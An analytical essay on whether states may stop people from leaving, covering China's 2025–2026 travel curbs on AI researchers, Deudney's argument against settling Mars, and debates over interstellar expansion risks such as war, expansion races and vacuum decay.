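China began with warnings in early 2025, when officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Timsina (2025) in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that American authorities would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) noted that this was not a formal ban.

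That spring, the parent firm of DeepSeek, the company behind a widely used open AI model, was holding the passports of important research staff, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had imposed the restrictions.

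Bloomberg reported that by May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry responsible did not answer questions. If they are accurate, China is selecting people for what they know and restricting their families too, as the Soviet Union did.

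A published regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 is narrower. It lets authorities bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exporting technology and may thereby endanger "industrial security or technological security". The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) points out that the regulation sets no time limit on these bans. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) concludes that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify a ban under this rule. That is a safeguard, but the approval system Bloomberg described does not seem to require any violation.

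Chinese officials defend the regulation as aimed at specific illegal acts. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a report by the state-run Global Times, unnamed experts point out that the United States and Australia can also refuse passports on security grounds. The comparison is partly fair. The Australian law, for example, requires a reasonable suspicion about what the particular person would do. The regulation's wording is still concerning. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that China can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

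None of these measures depends on a public prediction that a named researcher will help someone build a weapon. Some AI knowledge has military uses, so the concern with security may be sincere, but China's draft list of controlled technologies combines very different concerns. It would prohibit exporting certain methods for making pathogens more dangerous, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), and it adds twelve solar-power technologies. A leaked pathogen method could kill people in any country, while a leaked solar-panel manufacturing method would mostly cost Chinese manufacturers money.

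In the best-documented case, China seems to have been seeking commercial and strategic advantage. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore and sold itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion. In March 2026 officials called two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave. They had not been charged with anything, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. China then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Once that was under way, Beijing planned to let the founders return to Singapore, according to a Financial Times report cited in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Xiao and Ji still knew as much about AI as they had in March, so the ban makes more sense as leverage over the sale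 than as a way to stop them from revealing what they knew.

Under the main UN treaty on civil rights, a state may stop people from leaving only on certain grounds, and economic advantage is not one of them. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The limits may also encourage people to leave while they can. In December 2026, several Chinese AI workers who had recently moved to Singapore gave the reported restrictions on relatives as a reason not to return, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Better funding and access to American investors also drew people to Singapore. A few interviews with emigrants cannot show how many people the rules have kept in China.

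## Settlements on Mars

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments should stop anyone from settling Mars. He expects the settlers' descendants to become Earth's rivals and to have weapons that could ruin it. Unlike China's limits on AI researchers, which concern what a living person already knows, a ban on settling Mars would restrict people because of what their descendants might do generations later, even if the settlers themselves wish nobody any harm.

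Deudney would prohibit colonies on Mars and the asteroids, according to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*. He would also bar any single state or company from developing the means to change an asteroid's path, and have states give up their intercontinental ballistic missiles. He would keep satellites, robotic probes and research on the International Space Station, and he wants an international system for deflecting asteroids that threaten Earth.

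The ban would last "for at least several centuries", according to a passage from the book quoted in the philosopher Tony Milligan's *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024). Deudney would not reconsider it until people had brought nuclear weapons under control and stopped damaging the conditions that keep Earth habitable. For anyone now alive, the ban would be permanent. A small base on Mars does not seem to worry him much in itself, but Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space warfare, writes that Deudney fears what it might become.

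### Plans in late 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has postponed its first flight to Mars. It gave up the late-2026 launch opportunity to concentrate on the Moon, Pombo (2026) reported in *SpaceX posterga el viaje al Planeta Rojo para priorizar la Luna*. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey about every 26 months, so the next opportunity comes in late 2028 or early 2029.

Starship, the rocket SpaceX plans to use for Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It released a batch of communications satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety reasons, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Two weeks later, Jones (2026) wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that Starship still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. An independent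 settlement is much further off. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to build.

Deudney takes little comfort from delays of this kind. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), given before the book came out, he compared making space cheaper to reach with making uranium cheaper to enrich. He said that large-scale expansion would be very difficult to stop once it started.

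### Separation and divergence

Deudney's argument begins with the distance between worlds. He pictures a "solar archipelago" of worlds separated like Earth's continents before ocean travel connected them. Settlers would end up governing themselves, and no higher authority could settle their disputes with Earth. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Anarchy has often led to war on Earth, and Deudney sees no reason why it should be safer in space.

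Al Globus, who writes in favour of space settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that geopolitical theories are based on countries that stay in place. France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometres. Globus complains that Deudney does not explain how the theory should change to account for this. Nobody has evidence about how governments behave under those conditions, which is a good reason to be less confident in Deudney's forecast but not a reason to expect peace.

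The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees that anarchy in space would be dangerous, but he thinks settlements could join a federation from the day they are founded. Deudney himself measures distance by communication time, and by that measure Mars is closer to Earth than New Hampshire was to Georgia in 1787, when Americans wrote their federal constitution. Crawford points out that a message to Mars takes at most 20 minutes, while one between those two states could take weeks. Mars also passes the test Gottlieb takes from Kevin Kohler's study of past empires, that a government can hold places its army can reach in about six months.

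Both tests understate how hard Mars would be to govern. Messages can leave at any time, but police or soldiers would have to wait for the planets to line up, so help requested at the wrong moment might not set out for two years. Gottlieb mentions this only in a note. In 1837 the British magistrate at Port Natal could easily write to Cape Town for constables, but he never got them. Crawford's federation also depends on a world government that does not exist yet, though he thinks people will need one anyway to deal with dangers on Earth.

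Deudney expects settlers to change physically as well. Isolated populations adapt to their surroundings, and genetic engineering could speed this up. Groups that had diverged might feel little sympathy for each other. They might also be more willing to use biological weapons, because a disease that killed one group could spare the other. Peter McCluskey replies in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* that this danger is not new, citing the effect of smallpox in the Americas. The engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) adds in his review, also titled *Dark Skies*, that people will develop genetic engineering on Earth whether or not anyone leaves.

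Deudney's argument would be nearly as strong without the biology, because people don't have to differ biologically to go to war. The two sides in the American Civil War belonged to the same species and had lived under the same constitution for over seventy years.

### Asteroids and missiles

A society that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also learn to push one towards it, and a large enough impact could destroy civilisation or even the human species. Earth would be at a disadvantage in a war fought with asteroids. A rocket has to reach about 25,000 miles per hour to escape Earth's gravity, while dropping something on the planet is comparatively easy, as a sympathetic review in Boston Review explains.

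Globus thinks asteroids would make poor weapons. A suitable one might not pass near its target for hundreds of years. The attacker would often have to start moving it years or decades in advance, and a small error would make it miss. Anyone tracking asteroids would probably notice the change in its course. The defenders would have the easier task, because they would only need to make it arrive a few minutes early or late. Nuclear warheads are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide. Milligan also thinks the technology would help defenders, so the worst danger might last for a limited period, as it did in the Cold War.

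Globus is probably right about asteroids, but Deudney could make the same argument about nuclear weapons. If they are better for attacking Earth, as Globus claims, an independent Mars could build them instead.

People on Earth are also learning to move asteroids without settlers. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across and cut the time it takes to orbit a larger companion by roughly half an hour. A government on Earth that devastated the planet would kill its own people. A settlement on Mars would add a potential attacker whose people might survive, once they no longer needed supplies from Earth.

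Deudney counts ballistic missiles as space weapons because they fly through space on the way to their targets, and therefore concludes that space technology has already made nuclear war more likely. Globus compares this to blaming the car industry for tank warfare. Bowen points out that nobody calls an arrow an air weapon, and that satellites have also helped to keep the peace by monitoring arms agreements and giving warning of launches. The argument about Mars does not depend on this classification. Even if Deudney is right about missiles, they are evidence of how governments on Earth behave and have little bearing on how settlers would behave.

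### Despotism on Mars and on Earth

In a sealed habitat, the people who run the air and water supply have power over everyone else, and nobody can walk out. Deudney therefore expects settlements to become despotic. He points to ships, which he says are never democracies. McCluskey counters that eighteenth-century pirate crews often elected their captains. But a pirate who disliked the captain could hope to leave at the next port, which a Martian settler could not do. Crawford would place each colony under a federal constitution from the start, so that local rulers could not easily take away people's rights.

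The risk of tyranny seems real, but its main victims would be the settlers and their children. It adds to the danger for people on Earth only if despotic settlements are more likely to attack, which would need a separate argument.

Deudney also fears despotism on Earth. He argues that a threat from other worlds would push Earth's countries to unite under a powerful military government. Globus doubts that outside threats have this effect, because Britain and Switzerland did not become totalitarian, though they faced dangers similar to those of countries that did.

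The ban could create the kind of government Deudney wants to avoid. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, objects that Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. Law & Liberty's reviewer asks what other countries would do if the United States or China broke the agreement. Milligan thinks giving up settlement is not politically realistic, and would not be even if the danger were ten times greater. Deudney prefers treaties of mutual restraint, like those on nuclear arms, to a world state. But in 2016 he said that agreements of this general kind, including the main treaty on outer space, were decaying.

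### What the argument needs

The argument can be made in a shorter form that doesn't depend on new species, missiles as space weapons or despotic colonies. In this version, a settlement on Mars becomes independent and able to survive without Earth. No authority can settle disputes between the two worlds, and the settlers have weapons that could ruin Earth. Over several centuries, a dispute leads them to use those weapons.

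The last premise is the hardest to establish. The United States and Russia have been in much the same position since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and neither has used nuclear weapons on the other. Deudney could fairly reply that 77 years is short compared with several centuries. But if rivals with such weapons are bound to use them eventually, Earth is in great danger even if nobody ever goes to Mars.

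Milligan doubts that anyone can predict how such a complicated process will end. He regards space as a "normal domain", where people should expect familiar ethical problems in new surroundings, and he expects neither utopia nor catastrophe. Yet he calls *Dark Skies* by far the most rigorous statement of the pessimistic view, and supports its proposal to prevent any single government from controlling asteroid deflection. He also admits that a risk of extinction might justify caution even when the prediction is uncertain.

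### Colonies that became rivals

The main historical support for Deudney's forecast is that colonies have often turned against the countries that founded them. The oldest sea battle known to the Greek historian Thucydides was between Corinth and its colony, Corcyra. A later quarrel between them helped start the Peloponnesian War. English colonists in North America took about 150 years to rebel, according to a review in The New Atlantis. The reviewer suggests doubling or tripling that time for Mars because building a colony there would be much harder.

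McCluskey finds the British example reassuring. He counts about 11 years of war between Britain and its former colonies in four centuries, presumably the American War of Independence and the War of 1812. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became independent without fighting Britain. They also remained on good terms with Britain without forming a federation with it, although Deudney cites the failure to turn the British Empire into a federation as a warning for space. Spain's record is worse, since most of its mainland American colonies fought wars of independence in the early nineteenth century.

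In nearly all these wars, the imperial power sent an army to keep the colony, and the colonists fought to drive it out. American attacks on Britain itself were little more than raids, such as the one John Paul Jones led on the port of Whitehaven in 1778. This history gives good reason to expect that Martians will want independence and may fight for it, but much less reason to think they will try to destroy Earth. It also suggests that Earth could avoid some wars by letting settlements go, as Britain did with Canada.

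Counting years of war could still understate the danger. Eleven years of war in four hundred is a good record when armies have muskets, but if either side could ruin a planet, a single war might do so.

Mars also differs from the Americas in having no inhabitants, as far as anyone knows. Las Casas and Stockenström worried about people already living where the colonists were going, and a settlement on Mars would have no such victims. Deudney accepts this difference, as Fenwick notes, but draws another lesson from colonial history, that rival groups fight over access to new territory. Britain and France did so in the Ohio valley in the 1750s. Governments on Earth could fight over Mars long before settlers there could attack them. That danger is easier to foresee because it involves existing states, which could reduce it by agreeing on rules for settlement.

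A reviewer in The New Atlantis imagines a European adviser in about 1700 who correctly foresees the destruction of indigenous peoples and the wars over colonies, and who urges governments to have as little contact with the Americas as possible. The reviewer doubts that Deudney's approach can help anyone decide whether the resulting world would have been better than ours. It seems fairly clear that it would have been better for the peoples already living in the Americas. But protecting them would have been the adviser's best reason for restraint, and that reason doesn't apply to Mars, which is uninhabited.

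Settlers on Mars would also depend on their home country much longer than American colonists did. They could not breathe the air or plant crops in open ground, and Roy expects space settlements to need fresh supplies of plants, animals and microbes from Earth. For generations, a government on Earth could threaten Mars just by cancelling a shipment. Under the definition of domination used for these cases, Earth would therefore dominate Mars well before the reverse became possible.

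### A second home for humanity

Deudney's critics also say that staying on Earth is dangerous. Globus argues that a nuclear war or a large asteroid could wipe out a species confined to one planet. If there were self-sufficient settlements elsewhere, some people would survive and could later repopulate Earth. Gottlieb adds that settlements would not protect against disasters that spread from one world to the other, as a hostile artificial intelligence might.

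Two good replies to Deudney are that a Mars colony would depend on Earth for a long time and that a second home for humanity would be valuable, but they cannot both apply to the same colony at the same time. A colony that needs regular shipments from Earth is not much of a threat, but it is not a refuge either, because it would probably die if the shipments stopped. A colony that can survive alone could be both a refuge and a threat.

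Gottlieb proposes deciding whether to colonise space at all by comparing the risks of a future with settlements to the risks of a future without them, since some dangers that Deudney attributes to space would exist anyway. The answer also depends on how much weight someone gives to suffering compared with happiness. To find this out, Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment about a new world in which 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in a utopia. He asks how many happy people the world would need before someone was willing to create it.

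Someone who answers "a few hundred" and expects the future to be mostly happy should care a great deal about preventing extinction, and so would highly value a second home for humanity. Someone who answers "a billion" should care more about preventing a future with vast suffering, and might oppose settlement even if it made extinction less likely. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Mars and still disagree about settling it. Gottlieb hesitantly supports settlement.

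Deudney would probably say no whichever answer someone gave, because he thinks settlement increases both oppression and the risk of extinction. To choose between him and Globus, one would need to know whether a settlement prevents more extinction risk than it creates. Globus complains that Deudney never puts numbers on anything, but Globus does not estimate those two probabilities either. (Gottlieb's framework also covers settlements around other stars, where government from Earth would be practically impossible.)

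Milligan thinks the best reason for going into space is planetary science, which can help people understand climate change. Research on Venus, for instance, helped scientists to recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth. This example is limited as an objection to Deudney, because the research was done with telescopes and robotic probes, which Deudney would keep. Milligan replies that science on the scale he wants would need much larger infrastructure in space.

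### Who could refuse a departure

A government that accepted Deudney's argument would already have some legal means of stopping a departure. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and continuously supervise the space activities of their private companies. SpaceX therefore needs American permission to settle Mars, and the United States is responsible to other countries for what the company does there. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and the people in it. Britain claimed similar jurisdiction over the Cape emigrants in its Punishment Act of 1836.

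In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket. The agency also reviews what the rocket will carry, and it can refuse if the launch would endanger public safety, property, national security or foreign policy interests, or would conflict with the country's international obligations. Congress wrote these grounds to address dangers such as falling debris and hostile satellites. "National security" might be broad enough to cover a colony that could become an enemy in 2300, but refusing a licence for that reason would go well beyond that purpose. The agency licenses launches and re-entries but has no comparable power over what people do on Mars, so it could provide little of the continuing supervision that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

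Refusing a licence would be much easier to enforce than Britain's line of 1763, because a ship to Mars needs a huge rocket, which few organisations can build and which can't be hidden. But companies can look for another country to launch from. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm sent four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission, and the regulator later fined Swarm $900,000. A ban on Mars settlement would work only if every country with a suitable rocket refused to launch the settlers.

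In 2020 SpaceX added a clause to the terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, that treats Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority or sovereignty. The clause is right about sovereignty, since Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any country to claim Mars as its territory. But states keep their authority over their own spacecraft and companies there, and a contract between SpaceX and an internet customer cannot cancel the United States' obligations to other countries. The clause gives some support to Deudney's prediction that settlers will eventually reject Earth's authority, because the company that hopes to take them to Mars has already asked its customers to reject it.

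## Expansion to other stars

A government on Earth could put pressure on a young colony on Mars, but it would have almost no power over one around another star. Even the nearest other star is more than four light years away, so a message would take over four years to arrive and a reply would take as long to return. A ship sent to enforce an order would be slower still. The authority that approves the launch may therefore be the last one able to restrain the settlers.

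Some writers argue for restraint before that point, for three reasons. Settlements might fight each other out of fear. They might race for resources until only the fastest expanders are left at the frontier. Or one settlement among millions might set off a disaster that destroys all the others.

### War between strangers

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, made the argument from fear in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures* and summarised it for general readers in "Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space" (*Nautilus*, 2018). Deudney's book, then unpublished, inspired the article. Torres was also answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that failing to settle space would be a tragedy because an enormous number of worthwhile lives would never exist.

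Like Deudney, Torres expects isolated settlers to become different species, mainly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually one species might be unable to talk to another, or might doubt that the other was conscious and therefore doubt that killing it mattered.

Two such species could end up at war even if both wanted peace. Each builds defences in case the other attacks, but neither can be sure that the other's weapons are only for defence, so both keep building. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. People within a country escape it by having a state with police and courts, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres thinks the distances between stars make a Leviathan impossible there. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter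 of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth.

Torres doubts that billions of species could deter one another by threatening to retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did without a common ruler. A victim might not know who had attacked it, or the attack might destroy everything it could strike back with. A species that suspected its neighbour would some day attack would then have a reason to strike first.

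Danaher (2018) goes through Torres's journal article step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*. Torres considers the theories that democracies rarely fight each other and that trading partners rarely do, and answers that nobody can guarantee that colonies will be democracies or will trade. Torres recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and concludes that people should put off settling space: "the longer the delay, the better". Torres accepts that people will eventually have to leave Earth, because the Sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years, so this is an argument for a very long delay.

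### Reasons not to fight

Danaher points out that the argument establishes only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation would make war less likely, because people fight over things they both want, and settlers 200 light years apart would not need each other's resources. He also observes that people who treat every remote possibility of disaster as a reason to act are the most inclined to strike first. If so, spreading Torres's style of reasoning could make the feared war more likely.

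The political scientist Matthew Rendall supports the point about isolation with examples from Earth. Bolivia and Bhutan hardly interact, so they do not fight each other. South American states have fought each other relatively little, and one theory is that barriers such as the Amazon made war difficult and left them with less to fight about.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote the most detailed reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that an attacker would need enormous resources to carry an army across light years. The defenders would have the resources of a whole planetary system and could destroy anything worth stealing. An attacker who wanted raw materials could get them more easily from one of the billions of undefended stars.

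This is a strong argument against wars of plunder, but Torres was mainly worried about attacks meant to remove a threat. Destroying a settlement could take far fewer resources than conquering it. In a 2008 essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson expects even a moderately developed settlement to be able to repel invaders, but thinks attackers might have the resources for weapons that could destroy it from a distance.

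Defenders would also be able to counter some of those weapons. A laser or a fast projectile has to concentrate its energy on a small target, and the attacker sees only where that target was years ago. A space habitat that changes course at random would be very hard to hit. Settlers on a planet would be more exposed, because a planet cannot change course.

Ćirković also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who copy and redesign their own minds will have lost it. This does not answer Torres's argument, because a security dilemma requires only fear and uncertainty, which peaceful minds can have too. Ćirković is more convincing about the largest weapons. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and the destruction would take tens of millions of years.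 Torres's prediction of war therefore depends heavily on species using weapons that nobody knows how to build and that they may have little reason to use.

### The race outwards

Hanson's own argument does not depend on anyone being afraid. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out what a wave of alien settlers would look like, and his model applies equally to people. In the model, settlers send "seeds", craft that can start a colony, towards "oases" such as stars. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds, many of which are lost on the way.

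The number of new colonies that each colony founds is roughly

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered by the time of launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

If G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive, were greater than 1 at the frontier, some settlers could leave slightly earlier, or aim slightly further, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This would repeat until G fell to exactly 1. By then, each frontier colony would be putting everything it could into launches, because colonies that stopped to build something lasting would have fallen behind.

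This happens even if the first settlers are not greedy, as long as they differ in how fast they expand, their descendants resemble them, and nobody can make the fastest ones slow down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

In the 2008 essay he says that such a race could be prevented only while the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, when later, richer expeditions can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and everyone has much the same technology, nobody can catch the leaders. A restriction would have to bind everyone before then, because if ninety-nine groups agreed to hold back and one did not, that one would determine how fast the expansion went.

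In two versions of the model, Hanson found that even settlers who cared only about winning the race should stay at home until growth there slowed. If the model is right, they would lose little from a pause during the period of fastest growth.

Hanson wrote that he was neither praising this future nor warning against it. He claimed only that there was at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. The harm is also less serious than an attack, because frontier settlers take empty systems and third parties lose only resources they might have used later. Even that loss might be temporary, since a few colonists who stayed behind could eventually refill the abandoned regions. Waste on this scale might justify rules about how fast people expand, but it is a weaker reason for forbidding them to leave.

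### One disaster among many systems

The third argument applies even if settlements neither fight nor race. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, argues that a second home would not protect humanity from every disaster, because some disasters might spread between stars. A settlement could release self-replicating machines designed to destroy every civilisation they found, or create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

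Stone's clearest example is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a tiny region could drop into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. *Vacuum Decay*, a report on a survey of experts, explains that this change would alter the effective laws of physics and destroy everything it reached. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* calls the process "wildly unlikely". Stone worries that someone with far more advanced technology might cause it deliberately. He thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an enormous scale.

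Stone makes his main point with a graph, but it is easier to see with numbers. Let p be the chance that any one settled system triggers such a disaster in a given year, N the number of systems and T the number of years. One system gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. If p never changes and the systems act independently, all of them get through all the years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one trigger is therefore

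1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If p is one in a billion and N is 100 million, the expected number of triggers is N × p = 0.1 a year, or ten in a century. The chance of at least one trigger in that century is above 99.99 per cent.

| Settled systems | Expected triggers per year | Chance of a trigger in a century | Chance in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 per cent |
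| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 per cent | above 99.99 per cent |
| 100 million | 0.1 | above 99.99 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

Vacuum decay could spread no faster than light, which takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so not everyone would die in that century. But people in its path could neither see it coming nor stop it.

The danger comes from the large number of systems, as hardly any of them would ever cause a disaster. In this example, only about one system in ten million would cause one in a century. If an authority kept all the settlers at home to prevent a disaster, almost everyone it restricted would be a false positive. It also could not identify the dangerous settlements in advance, because the people who might cause a disaster would be the settlers' distant descendants.

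The calculation also shows a problem with a test that Ćirković uses to dismiss such worries. Some risk analysts treat a man-made risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. The usual benchmark is the risk of an asteroid impact that causes extinction, which is about one in 100 million a year. Each system in the example passes easily, at one in a billion, but the combined risk from all 100 million systems is ten million times the benchmark. The test works for a civilisation on one planet, but a civilisation on many planets has to apply it to the total risk.

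### Where the calculation can fail

If such disasters are physically impossible, p is zero, and so is the chance of a disaster across any number of systems. Let q be the probability that they are possible. The overall chance of a disaster is then q times the result above, so it cannot exceed q.

The evidence on vacuum decay suggests that q is well below 1. *Destroying the universe* gives a 70 per cent chance that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, is not in its most stable state, but it concludes that people could probably never trigger vacuum decay deliberately. Damon Binder, whose work on the question Forethought cites, puts the chance that they could, even with the best technology physics allows, at about 25 per cent.

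Stone had used 50 per cent, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced technology could produce anything the laws of physics permit. One commenter replied that those laws also permit a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. The objection seems right, and it makes an estimate like Binder's more reasonable than Stone's.

Vacuum decay was one of ten dangers on Stone's list. For each, he estimated the chance that it was real and the chance that it could end a galactic civilisation. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is a genuine threat is more than 99 per cent. But the three largest contributions come from self-replicating machines, superintelligent AI and hostile aliens, and all three depend largely on whether attack beats defence. Without them, the chance is about 74 per cent. Much of that comes from the flat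 10 per cent he gave to several speculative ideas in physics, a figure closer to a placeholder than an estimate.

Stone has since become less sure. He had believed that attack would always win in the end, but in his follow-up of February 2026, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, he thinks physics probably favours defence. He puts the chance that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. Even at those odds, expanding without precautions would be an extraordinary risk.

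The chance p could also fall as people learn more. Suppose it starts at one in a trillion a year for each of 100 million systems. If it stays there, the chance that at least one system triggers a disaster passes 60 per cent within 10,000 years. If it halves every century, the total chance over all future time is only about 2 per cent. But if p started at one in a billion, halving would not help, because a disaster would be almost certain in the first century. Safety therefore has to improve before there are many systems, and faster than their number grows.

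Even ships travelling close to the speed of light would need thousands of years to reach 100 million stars, so some commenters expect later generations to have time to solve the problem if it turns out to be real. One wrote under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that people would almost certainly create superintelligent AI first, which could then govern the settlements. Stone answered that AI short of superintelligence might speed up technology enough for someone to launch too soon. He admitted that a faster ship could probably overtake an early, slow one, though the slow ship's passengers might not welcome a government sent after them.

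The formula also assumes that the star systems act independently, which they might not. If identical AIs ran every settlement and always made the same decisions, 100 million star systems would carry roughly the same risk as one. The chance of a trigger in a century would fall from near certainty to one in ten million. But if the shared design were dangerous, it would be dangerous everywhere. Settlers who converged on the same moral views would also be less independent, and Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed.

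### How many settlements are enough

Dispersal protects people against disasters that cannot spread between planets. If each planet had a 10 per cent chance of a fatal local disaster in some period, the chance of losing them all would be 1 per cent with two planets and 0.1 per cent with three. But the chance that somebody triggers a disaster that does spread would double with two planets and triple with three. The first few settlements therefore provide most of the protection, while every new one adds to the risk of a spreading disaster.

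*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that 100 billion settled systems would go through "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". Stone infers that some number of independent settlements is best, though nobody knows what it is.

Rendall thinks dispersal could protect people against more than local disasters. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology can travel as information, but somebody has to receive it. Some groups would settle distant planets to get away from everyone else, and would refuse all contact. Only a few of these groups would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. He accepts that hiding would not help against vacuum decay. He adds that this does not show that people should go, since the overall result could be bad even if a few settlements turned out well.

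In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), the writer Brian Tomasik argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering. He would still let people go, since many care deeply about spreading into space, in return for stronger measures against future suffering.

### The charge of repression

Ćirković's most serious objection to Torres is that the argument would also justify "unavoidably repressive control" on Earth. If differences between groups lead to war, they are dangerous wherever the groups live, and should be more so on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach. People who stay will also alter their bodies and minds in different ways, so a government that accepted the argument would have to suppress that as well. Ćirković finds this repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity.

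Torres has a partial answer to Ćirković. On Earth, a state can keep the peace between groups that differ, so it doesn't need to make them alike. Differences become dangerous when nobody can enforce the law, as would happen across interstellar distances. But a ban on leaving would require coercion, as would Deudney's ban on settling Mars, and it might have to last even longer. Ćirković may therefore be right about what enforcing the ban would take, even if he is wrong about what Torres's argument implies for life on Earth in general.

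In a footnote he asks whether George III would have been justified in denying the American colonists representation if the king had foreseen the Revolutionary War and the War of 1812. He plainly expects the answer to be no. The comparison is good because a ruler who predicts a rebellion and tightens his control may provoke it, as British restrictions helped to do in America.

Ćirković adds that a humanity that stayed at home would leave the galaxy to any other intelligent species. If Torres were right about how violent space-faring species are, Earth would be an easy target for them. Torres assumes that no other species can settle the universe. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a ban on human settlement would not bind other species.

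### Removing the danger without staying at home

Stone's first essay would let people leave only if a system of government travelled with them or ahead of them. The system would have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid, and it would have to know every way a spreading disaster could arise, watch for one and be able to stop it. He said that some of these conditions "basically describe God". He preferred to avoid interstellar travel until someone had solved the problem. There seems to be no hurry, since he cites a median forecast of 2248 for the first mission.

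In his follow-up, he looks for less extreme solutions. He argues that a disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant, so changing one of these conditions would be enough.

- To limit power, settlements could agree never to control enough energy to cause a disaster. Somebody would have to enforce the limit, and that enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Settlements could police each other instead, but a few of them could secretly combine their resources.
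- To limit divergence, every system could run similar AI and receive updates from a common centre. An error at the centre would then reach everyone.
- To limit abundance, people could stay near the Sun and send machines to collect energy and materials, or live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside.

Stone does not choose between these options. He considers detailed plans premature and thinks making AI safe is the most useful work now. Some of the options would fail if there were aliens, because no human agreement could limit the aliens' number or power.

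### A nightwatchman on every probe

The most specific proposal is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It would let settlers leave only if a superintelligent AI went with them to enforce a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "nightwatchman state", a government that does nothing except protect people and property and enforce contracts.

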